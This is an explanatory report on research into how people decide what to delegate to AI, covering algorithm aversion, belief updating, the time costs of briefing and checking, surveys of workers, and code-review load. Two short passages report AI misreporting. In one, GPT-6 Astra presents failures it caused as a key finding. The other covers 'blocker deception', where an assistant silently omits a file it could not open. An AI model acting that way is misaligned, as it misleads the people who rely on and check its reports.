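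*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans across 93 kinds of decision. It found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

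The table shows the average preference for AI over humans in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's responses vary, after the researchers removed eight outliers. Negative numbers mean that people preferred humans.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High AI capability | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| Low AI capability | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Results vary a lot around these averages. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI is highly capable, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to +0.67, so the next experiment could find slight aversion.

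People may want a human for personal matters, even when the AI is more accurate, for reasons unrelated to ability. But some of this preference comes from doubt about what AI can do. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that people feel AI can't grasp their personal situations, even if it was trained on a lot of data. A patient may be right to think this of some systems but not others.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. People responded more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion shrank over the two decades of research and came close to zero in the most recent years, especially when researchers asked about performance or competence. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. Responses to robots were the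 most negative in the consumer studies, whereas the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

People seem less willing to let AI make decisions about employees and job applicants than to let it handle tasks such as sorting invoices. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies and found that, on measures such as fairness and trust, employees and applicants reacted negatively to algorithmic decisions.

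Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments and found that attempts to reduce aversion had a modest effect on average (0.23) and a larger one when they changed the setting in which people used the algorithm (0.55). They recommend further testing of methods such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. That might persuade a doubtful clerk to use a good system, but it would be just as likely to persuade her to give it the invoices it misreads. To delegate well, she needs to know which tasks the AI does well.

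### One AI, three tasks

Many people use the same chatbot to edit a letter and plan a holiday, so their experience with one task may affect what they expect from it on the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, after preregistering their hypotheses and planned analysis. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on ten questions in each of three tasks. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to fix its accuracy.

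| Task | What people had to do | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Judge whether a sentence was correct | 30% |
| Travel | Plan a one-day itinerary | 60% |
| Visual questions | Answer a question about a picture | 90% |

Each person did the tasks in a random order. For every question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

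The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a series of right and wrong answers, it gives

Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest, and n is the number of answers that the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts out thinking the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the first answer is wrong, their belief should fall by 0.7 / 10, or 7 points, to 63%.

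People changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they would have under the rule (a ratio of 0.52). The person in the example would end up at about 66%. Biswas and colleagues estimated n by asking people to predict what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. People therefore moved about half as far as their own predictions implied, though some of the gap may come from careless predictions. Only 3,430 changes in belief passed the strictest quality checks, but looser checks gave similar ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

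Slow updating and algorithm aversion, in which people give up on an algorithm too quickly, seem contradictory but may both occur. People might react too weakly to everyone's mistakes and still react more strongly to an algorithm's than to a colleague's. Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a human, whereas this experiment had no human assistant.

### How much carries over

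People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task with belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry beliefs from one task to the next. But people who are generally optimistic about the AI would rate it highly on both tasks even if they carried nothing over. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the difference shrank to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. That comparison probably underestimates carry-over, since each person changed tasks only twice, but it shows that much of the original link may come from optimism.

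The random order of tasks gives better evidence. For every 10 points of accuracy the AI showed on one task, people's starting belief on the next was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% of the visual questions right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. Differences in optimism can't easily explain this, because the order was random. The nature of the tasks still might, because grammar was always paired with the least accurate AI and pictures with the most accurate.

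Carry-over is probably real, but it was small in this experiment. People's general trust in automation mattered more. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale went with a starting belief that was roughly 8 points higher.

The researchers treat any carry-over of expectations from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. If an assistant writes flawless French, that is some evidence that it can also write German, and a sensible person would raise their expectations a little. This is a mistake only if they raise them more than the similarity between the tasks justifies.

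### From belief to delegation

People delegated more when they rated the AI's ability higher. In the researchers' model, rating it 40 percentage points higher, for example 80% rather than 40%, was associated with roughly double the odds of delegating. A person who would have delegated half the questions would then delegate about two-thirds.

People who were more confident in themselves were less likely to delegate, and this link was almost as strong as the one between beliefs about the AI and delegation. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were 40 points more confident in themselves had a little over half the odds of delegating. The paper's abstract emphasises beliefs about the AI over self-confidence, but these figures suggest that people weigh both.

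Learning how accurate the AI was was easier in the experiment than it would be in most jobs. People saw the correct answer immediately every time, and they saw the AI's answer even when they hadn't delegated. The differences in accuracy were also very large. An AI that is right 30% of the time about whether a sentence is correct does worse than a coin toss. People using a real AI assistant have to notice smaller differences with less feedback.

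### An assistant with uneven abilities

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) and other research use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly. The paper suggests that delegation helps specifically with tasks that match the AI's strengths. But two tasks on opposite sides of the boundary can look almost the same.

Suppose Ines has to check 200 delivery notes against orders. Half are typed, and half are photographs of notes with quantities that drivers corrected by hand. She gets 90 of the typed notes and 85 of the photographed ones right. The AI assistant gets 98 of the typed notes right but only 60 of the photographed ones. Ines knows her own accuracy on both kinds, so she can delegate the wrong notes only if she misjudges the assistant's.

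| What Ines believes about the assistant | What she delegates | Notes checked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| It is right 98% of the time | Everything | 158 |
| It is right 60% of the time | Nothing | 175 |
| It is right 79% of the time | Nothing | 175 |
| It is right on 98% of typed notes and 60% of photographed ones | The typed notes | 183 |

If she tries the assistant on typed notes first, she may come to trust it with everything and do worse than if she had never used it. If she starts with photographs, she may give up on it and miss its help with the typed notes.

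In the third row, Ines correctly believes that the assistant is right 79% of the time on average, yet this leads to the same result as believing it is right only 60% of the time. The average doesn't match the assistant's accuracy on either kind of note. More experience won't help as long as she keeps adding it to a single overall impression.

Such impressions are natural because they are fairly reliable when judging people. A colleague who reads typed notes almost perfectly can usually read a driver's handwriting too. Ines has no such reason to assume that tasks people find easy are also easy for an AI.

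### What to tell people before they delegate

Ines would do better if someone told her how accurate the assistant is on each kind of note. Spitzer and colleagues tested this sort of information in an experiment where participants could delegate judgments about whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw four characteristics of each of 12 strangers.

The researchers divided people into four groups. One group got no extra information. Another could see how incomes varied with each characteristic, such as occupation. A third could see how accurate the AI was for people with different characteristics, and the last could see both.

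| Extra information | Gain in team accuracy over no information |
|---|---|
| Incomes | 1.7 points (not significant) |
| AI's accuracy | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Both | 7.2 points |

The two kinds of information probably work together because delegating requires a comparison. Suppose a participant has to judge whether a nurse who works 40 hours a week earns more than $50,000. If they know only that about half of such nurses do, they can see that the case is hard, but not whether the AI would do better. Knowing only that the AI is right about 80% of nurses doesn't tell them whether they could match that. With both facts, they can see that the AI is the better choice.

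People who saw only the AI's accuracy delegated about 1.8 more of the 12 cases than people who saw only the incomes. But those who saw both did not delegate significantly more than those who saw nothing, so their gain came mostly from choosing better cases. The information seems to have helped by changing how suitable people thought the AI was for each case and how difficult they thought the case was. Their confidence in themselves did not explain the gain, though better self-assessment did explain part of the improvement among the estate agents.

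However, people could contribute little to the task. In a pre-test, they were right 57% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so the results may not apply to experts.

*Enhancing AI Use* describes an experiment with a similar result. Showing people only how certain the AI was before they decided, or only whether it had been right afterwards, either had no effect on the team's performance or made it worse. Showing both led people to delegate more often and more effectively. A certainty of 90% means little to people until they have seen how often the AI is right at that level.

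### Beliefs about last year's model

Suppose Ines works this out and delegates only the typed notes, which gets the most notes right with the current assistant. A year later, her firm replaces the model behind the assistant, and the new one gets 99 of 100 typed notes and 95 of 100 photographed notes right. If she still delegates only the typed notes, she and the assistant will get 184 of the 200 notes right, whereas delegating all of them would get 194 right.

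Experience can make such a belief harder to correct. Suppose Ines checked the old model's answers on 100 photographed notes, found 60 right, and treats the new model as the same assistant. Even if she followed Bayes' rule exactly, she would typically need to see more than 250 of the new model's answers before rating it above her own 85% accuracy. If she gave the old model's record the weight of only ten answers, she would need about 26. She would need more in both cases if she updated her belief at half the speed Bayes' rule prescribes.

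Ines may never see those answers. The people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the AI's answer whether or not they delegated. But if Ines never gives the new model any photographs, she won't see how well it reads them, and she'll get no evidence from its work that might change her low opinion of it.

Research on attitudes to AI has the same problem. The newest article in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues dates from 2022, so the analysis mostly covers reactions to systems older than ChatGPT. Its general finding about capability and personal treatment may well still hold, but people could now judge many tasks differently.

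Ines would learn more from a small test than from her memory. She could give the new model 20 photographed notes that she has already checked. It would get about 19 right, while the old model would get about 12, so she could notice the difference in an afternoon.

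## The cost of instructing an AI and checking its work

Even if Ines knows exactly how accurately she and the assistant read each kind of delivery note, she may have a good reason to do some of the work herself. Delegating takes time, which a rule that compares only accuracy leaves out. She has to explain the job, check the result and fix any mistakes, and for a small or unusual job that can take longer than doing it.

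### Why instructions are incomplete

People know more than they can say. The economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out in the 1960s that we can recognise a familiar face without being able to explain how. Autor argued that many everyday jobs had been hard to automate because programmers couldn't write down rules that the people doing the work couldn't put into words.

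Language models avoid part of this problem by learning from examples, so a chatbot can write a polite letter without anyone defining politeness for it. But a general model hasn't learned what Ines picked up in her years at the firm. Suppose she asks for "a firm but friendly reply" to a customer who won't pay. She knows that this customer disputes every December invoice and pays in January, but she doesn't think to mention it. She can also tell when a letter is too friendly, but she couldn't say where the line is. Her instructions leave out both, though Polanyi's paradox covers only her feel for tone, since she could put the customer's habits into words.

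Many gaps in an AI's information are ones the person could fill, but explaining would take too long. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, goes through emails one person received and explains why an AI didn't handle them. For an email about a possible job, the AI had no information about the recipient's interest or schedule. For a follow-up about a project, it had no record of what the two people had discussed. Typing these details into a chatbot would be most of the work of writing the reply. Access to a calendar and old messages would help with some of these emails, but probably wouldn't show whether the person wants the job.

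People who can't describe what they want can show examples instead, though this doesn't always work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a graph cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart, and probably couldn't have listed every rule behind it.

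People sometimes find out what they want only by reading a draft that gets it wrong. When Ines reads the letter, she realises it shouldn't mention lawyers. Part of the briefing then happens during the checking, which makes it hard to estimate in advance how much effort the job will take.

### When delegating saves time

Delegating saves time on average if

Time to do it oneself > briefing time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to redo the task)

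Suppose a report would take Ines 60 minutes to write. She needs 10 minutes to brief the AI and 15 to check the result. If the report is unusable, she still has to spend the full 60 minutes writing it herself.

| Chance of failure | Briefing | Checking | Redoing, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 min | 15 min | 18 min | 43 min |
| 60% | 10 min | 15 min | 36 min | 61 min |

Delegating a report saves her 17 minutes if the AI fails 30% of the time, but takes her one minute longer than doing it herself if the AI fails 60% of the time. The break-even failure rate is about 58%, so even an AI that fails half the time would save her five minutes per report. If she wrongly believes that an AI with a 30% failure rate fails 60% of the time, she will do the report herself and spend 17 minutes more than she needed to.

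Delegating is much less likely to save time on short tasks. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write but needs 10 minutes of briefing and 15 of checking, delegating it takes five minutes longer than writing it, even if the AI never fails. A person who writes her own short letters and delegates her long reports may therefore be acting consistently.

Reusing a briefing saves time. If one 10-minute briefing serves ten similar reports, it adds only a minute to each, and delegating a report takes 52 minutes even at the 60% failure rate. A longer briefing can also save time. If ten extra minutes of explanation cut the failure rate from 60% to 30%, the total for one report would fall from 61 minutes to 53. Another ten minutes to get from 30% to 20% would save only six minutes of redoing, so at some point she should stop explaining and accept the remaining risk of failure.

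A bad draft may also be worth repairing. If fixing it takes 20 minutes instead of 60, delegating takes 37 minutes on average at the 60% failure rate.

All these figures are averages, which can be irrelevant when there is a deadline. When the AI fails and Ines has to start again, she spends 85 minutes. If the report is due in 70 minutes, delegating at a 30% failure rate means a 30% chance of being late, whereas writing it herself leaves ten minutes to spare. She might sensibly refuse to delegate, even though delegating would save her time over a year.

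The condition also assumes that 15 minutes of checking catches every failure, and it leaves out the price of the AI. It counts only Ines's own time, since she can do something else while the AI works.

### What workers report

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults between 10 and 19 July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Participants came from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses, so the answers should represent US workers better than an open online poll would.

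In the survey, 20% of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7%. These tasks may be unusually easy to hand over to AI. Someone who delegated a task to a contractor already had to write instructions and check the result, so replacing the contractor with an AI adds less work than delegating for the first time.

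AI did part of a task more often than all of it. Use was highest for designing computer systems or software, but even among workers who do this task, 57% used AI for it and only 10% had it do all or nearly all of the work.

| | AI does part of the task | AI does most or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Task takes less time than before | 37% | 53% |
| Task takes more time than before | About one in six | About one in six |

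The figures don't show that delegating more of a task causes the time saving, so they don't establish that people should delegate more. Epoch AI offers two other explanations. People may delegate more of a task when they are already trying to save time, or when the task is one that AI happens to do well. If workers roughly follow the condition above, they will fully delegate tasks when doing so is worthwhile and keep the rest, and that selection alone will make the fully delegated tasks look better. The time figures also leave out people who gave up on AI, such as a bookkeeper who tried it on her records and found it slow.

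It is also unclear why some tasks take longer with AI. Instructing the AI and checking its work may use up the time it saves, or AI may let workers do more of the task or do it better. An analyst who now makes ten charts instead of two spends more time, but that time isn't necessarily wasted.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that early code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects, even though developers thought well of them. Later experiments on isolated programming tasks found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster, but the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that AI from early 2025 made them 19% slower. Because the results vary so much, a worker's impression of having saved time is weak evidence.

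Workers said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid only 5%. But they used only 6% with no changes, so nearly all outputs took some work. Light editing doesn't prove good quality, because a worker who reads a report closely and finds it sound would describe their edits the same way as one who barely looks. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

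### How much of the work needs fixing

Epoch has also tested AI on tasks from Epoch's own work, and people who knew what a good result looked like graded the output by hand. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

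In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reached the same conclusion about newer models. None of the six models tested on Epoch's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

None of the output on these tasks could be used as it stood, so by that standard the failure rate was 100%. Delegating could still have saved time. In the example of the 60-minute report, briefing and checking take 25 minutes, so even a draft that always needs fixing saves time if the fixing takes less than 35. A score of 65% doesn't show whether the fixing would be that quick because, as Hong and colleagues warn, the models may have met the easier standards and missed the ones that take people longest.

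One of their cases shows why checking can be slow. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who skimmed the write-up would have believed a false result, and catching the error required understanding how the experiment worked.

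Epoch's tasks were probably harder than most of what the surveyed workers gave to AI, and its graders were probably stricter. The test also leaves out some work that AI does well, such as a basic chart-making task that the researchers dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Both sets of results can be right, since many everyday outputs need only a light edit, while research and design work still needs expert review.

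Checking takes less effort when an AI reports the obstacles that blocked its work. If it leaves them out, the person has to find them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem under the name "blocker deception".

Suppose Ines asks for the total that twelve customers owe, and the assistant can't open one customer's file. If it tells her, she spends a minute finding the file. But if it just gives her the total for the other eleven, nothing on the page looks wrong, and she would have to count the customers or go back to the files to find the error. If she has to do that every time, she might as well add up the figures herself.

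### When someone else does the checking

So far Ines has checked the AI's work herself, but in many jobs a colleague does the checking. A person can then save time by delegating while the firm loses time. If a colleague spends the 15 minutes checking the report with the 60% failure rate, Ines spends 46 minutes on average and saves 14. Together they spend 61 minutes, one more than if she had written the report herself and nobody had needed to check it.

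The work of instructing an AI and checking its output is easiest to study at software firms because they record who wrote and who reviewed each change. A study by He and colleagues examined a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

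Pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But the company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

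The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers approved more pull requests without doing much more careful checking.

This didn't cause any obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are rough measures, and He and colleagues point out that they miss defects nobody has traced yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also a favourable case because it didn't limit what engineers could spend on AI. Spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

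AI's share of the doubling is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use it. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output by about half. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026, and may or may not be due to AI. The review backlog is more certain because it comes from simple counts of pull requests and reviewers.

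The evidence is mixed on whether a single AI-written change takes more effort to review. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author. They also drew about 9% more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Either way, the extra effort per change adds much less work than having three times as many changes.

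People also check less outside firms with output targets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, most pull requests that people had made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny for their AI-assisted pull requests than core members did, though one would expect their work to need more checking. For code that people wrote alone, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

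Skipping some checks may be reasonable. If an AI fails 30% of the time and each check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who catches every failure finds one for every 50 minutes of work. At a 2% failure rate, the reviewer spends 12.5 hours per failure found. Skipping the check then saves time unless a missed failure would take at least 12.5 hours longer to deal with than a caught one. It obviously saves time for a typo on an internal page, but probably not for a change to the payroll system. Silent approval looks the same in both cases, so the records can't show whether reviewers deliberately skipped checks on harmless changes or were just tired.

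People who prefer bounded autonomy, where the AI does the work and a person approves it, are choosing the part of the job that grows with the AI's output. A second AI could review the first one's work, and developers already use AI heavily in code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then went over themselves. The study doesn't show that AI review solves the problem of volume, though. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, and 89% of the developers also had to spend time checking whether the AI's comments were valid.

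## Tasks people want to keep for reasons other than accuracy

People would keep some tasks even if an AI needed no briefing, made no mistakes and left nothing to check, because they care about more than accuracy and time. Someone who knits for pleasure won't give up knitting because a machine does it faster, and many people would still write their own condolence notes.

At least four reasons for keeping a task can outlast any improvement in AI:

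- control, when a person wants to decide how something turns out;
- responsibility, when someone wants a human to answer for the result;
- care, when doing the task personally shows another person that they matter;
- the worth of doing it oneself, when a person values the activity or what they learn from it.

In practice, these reasons mix with doubts about accuracy. A patient who insists on a doctor may want someone to hold responsible, or may think that doctors make fewer mistakes. One way to find out is to ask whether the patient would still choose the doctor if the AI were known to make fewer mistakes, since a patient whose objection was about accuracy would switch to the AI.

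### A condolence note, a diagnosis and a hobby

People may want to do some tasks themselves because the effort shows care. Suppose the father of one of Ines's colleagues dies. The office AI could write a more graceful condolence note than Ines can, but part of what the colleague values is that Ines stopped what she was doing and thought about her. If anything, improving the AI makes a graceful note weaker evidence of effort, because anyone can produce one in seconds. Ines could keep full control of the wording by editing an AI draft however she liked, but the note would still show less care than one she had written from scratch.

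In medical decisions, patients may care about responsibility and control as well as accuracy. Even if an AI reads lung scans more accurately than a radiologist, a patient may want a doctor to sign the report, because a doctor can explain the decision, face a complaint and lose a licence. Control matters more in deciding whether to operate. That depends partly on how the patient weighs a longer life against months of recovery, which an accurate reading of the scan doesn't settle. Even if an AI correctly predicted the patient's choice, some patients would still want to make it themselves.

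People do hobbies mainly for the activity itself. Shops sold cheap sweaters long before AI, and people kept knitting. Doing the work also matters in learning, but for a more practical reason. A student who delegates a set of exercises gets correct answers but misses the practice the exercises were meant to provide.

Control is the hardest of the four to separate from accuracy. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club share each move with an AI. On every turn, the player decided whether to choose the kind of piece or where to move it, and the AI made the other choice. Many players felt that choosing the piece gave them more control. But when the researchers asked beforehand about imaginary partners, 13 players wanted to choose the piece if the partner was weaker or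 about as good as they were, while 14 preferred to leave that choice to a stronger partner. For most players, the wish for control seems to have depended on how well the partner played.

In the interviews, one player chose the piece to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", which a better AI would make unnecessary. Another liked to "have some idea in your head and watch it probably get executed", and might want to keep choosing even if their partner were a grandmaster.

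### Which parts of life people would hand over

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues covers a much wider range of tasks, 45 in all, from nine areas of life. Each of the 289 participants rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do the task completely. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

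| Area | Average preference for automation |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most of these averages are close to 2, "a moderate amount". People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. For mental health, the share who wanted none was 32%, though 10% still wanted the AI to do everything. The high score for communication is compatible with the condolence note example because the tasks in that area included translating, summarising meetings and dealing with customer service, which few people do to show affection.

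Participants also rated how much they would trust AI agents, human workers and human-AI teams with each task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). On average, they trusted teams (3.43) about as much as human workers alone (3.41) and more than AI agents alone (3.02).

Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model to test which attitudes were associated with a wish to delegate, holding the other measured factors constant. The table shows how much the preference for automation, rated from 0 to 4, differed for each extra point on the other ratings.

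| Attitude or experience | Difference in preferred automation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead when working in a team | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task (yes rather than no) | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy | 0.00 (not significant) |

The best evidence here that people value doing tasks themselves is that those who worried about fulfilment wanted less automation, though the effect was small. Someone who was extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less automation than someone who wasn't worried at all, whereas the difference between complete trust and none was about 1.9 points. The 0.3-point difference is an average over all the tasks, including ones that probably fulfil very few people, such as sorting receipts for reimbursement. The model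 didn't include a test of whether the worry matters more for tasks like writing stories.

People were most concerned about privacy in mental health and personal finance, and they may well hold back for that reason. The privacy result means only that privacy concern adds no information after accounting for how much a person trusts the AI, what they expect to save and so on. If people trust an AI less because they fear what happens to their data, the measured effect of trust will include the effect of that fear.

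Two other ratings made no significant difference either: how much a task affected a person's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. This may be because some people hold on to tasks that matter to their families, while others want all the help they can get with them.

The participants had all used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude to it, so a more sceptical group might want to keep more tasks. They also judged descriptions rather than working agents. The wording "could do this task for you completely" doesn't specify that the AI would do it well, so some answers may still reflect doubts about quality.

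### Letting the AI work but not decide

Asked how they would like the AI to do a task, one participant wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This is an example of bounded autonomy, since the participant keeps the final say. Wheeler and colleagues separate four things that a single scale of automation combines: how much of the work the AI does, how involved the person stays, who directs the work, and whose approval counts. A person can therefore delegate nearly all the work and still keep the right to approve it.

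The number of people who want this is less clear than the researchers' summary suggests. Of 2,156 usable answers to the open question, 66% asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside the person, 48% asked it to carry out the task itself, and 26% did both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. That figure may understate how many people want this, since nobody asked them about approval and some may have taken it for granted. On the other hand, the question went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task, and asking for help isn't the same as asking for the final say. The answers are fairly good evidence that people want to stay involved, but much weaker evidence that they want a veto.

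Whether a veto would satisfy them depends on why they wanted to keep the task.

| Reason for keeping the task | Is approving the AI's work enough? |
|---|---|
| Control over the outcome | Usually, if the person can change or reject the result |
| Responsibility for it | Only if the person understands what they are approving |
| Showing care | Often not, since the other person wanted their time and attention |
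| The worth of doing it | No, because approving a sweater isn't knitting |

Bounded autonomy suits scheduling an appointment or deciding on a loan better than writing a condolence note. Survey answers varied similarly. In 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to carry out the task itself, while in 92% of answers about emotional distress, they asked for help or company in working through it.

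Workers also appear to want a good deal of involvement. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Its Human Agency Scale runs from 1, where the AI handles the task alone, to 5, where the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Level 3, an equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

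Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but describe the ratings as the level of human agency workers desire. A translator who answers "considerable" may love translating or may think that AI translates badly. Part of the gap between workers and experts is therefore probably a disagreement about what AI can do. The experts knew more about AI, but they were not obviously right, because the workers knew more about the jobs. Wheeler and colleagues used a nearly identical question, which has the same weakness.

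A separate question gives better evidence because workers had to say how much they would want an AI to do a task if it could do it completely. They gave a positive answer for 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship). In arts, design and media, workers welcomed automation of only 17.1% of tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious but specified "No content creation".

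Workers also wanted less automation where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). This reason for keeping a task gets stronger as AI improves. It differs from the other four because the worker wants to keep the income, so a proofreader with a guaranteed salary might happily give up proofreading.

Even so, accuracy was the most common worry. About 28% of participants expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% said that it lacked human qualities. Shao and colleagues collected this data in the first five months of 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so doubts about reliability may have shrunk more than the other concerns.

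### Why leaders keep conversations for themselves

Managers spend much of their working time communicating, and an AI assistant could talk to a hundred employees at once. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues ran four preregistered studies of whether leaders would let an AI assistant speak to employees on their behalf. The researchers expected leaders to be reluctant because leaders are supposed to show care for employees and stay in control.

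In the first study, 206 US managers said how often they would use an AI assistant, rather than ask in person, to collect feedback from their direct reports. On average, they would use it 44% of the time, significantly below half, and about one in six would never use it. In explaining when they wouldn't use it, 53% of the managers cited reasons related to showing care and 28% cited reasons related to control.

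People's explanations of their own choices aren't always reliable, so the second study varied care and control directly. The researchers asked 1,199 US adults, nearly all employed, to imagine managing a marketing team of 20. Everyone read an email that ChatGPT had written to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Half read a warm email, and the other half read an efficient, distant one. Separately, half learned that managers could fully customise the AI's rules, and half that they couldn't.

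| Version of the assistant | Share of communication people would give it |
|---|---|
| Warm email | 31.7% |
| Distant email | 21.6% |
| Manager can customise it | 28.9% |
| Manager can't customise it | 24.3% |

Both changes had an effect, independently of each other, and the effect of care was about twice as large. But a warm reply to an overwhelmed employee is also a better reply, so some of the ten points may reflect the quality of the AI's work rather than a wish to show care. People who read the warm email would still have kept about two-thirds of the communication for themselves.

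The third study tested whether managers dislike having anyone speak for them. In it, 302 managers were offered either an AI assistant or a human executive assistant to pass on schedules, deadlines and other routine messages. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and both assistants were described as making no errors. If the managers had only disliked delegating, they should have been equally reluctant in both cases.

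| | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of communication managers would delegate | 48.8% | 41.3% |
| Average rating for showing care | 4.06 | 3.62 |
| Average rating for keeping control | 4.15 | 3.98 (difference not significant) |

Managers kept about 51% of the communication for themselves when their assistant was human and 59% when it was an AI. A general dislike of delegating may therefore explain most of their reluctance to use the AI, but not the extra 7 or 8 percentage points, which were specific to AI.

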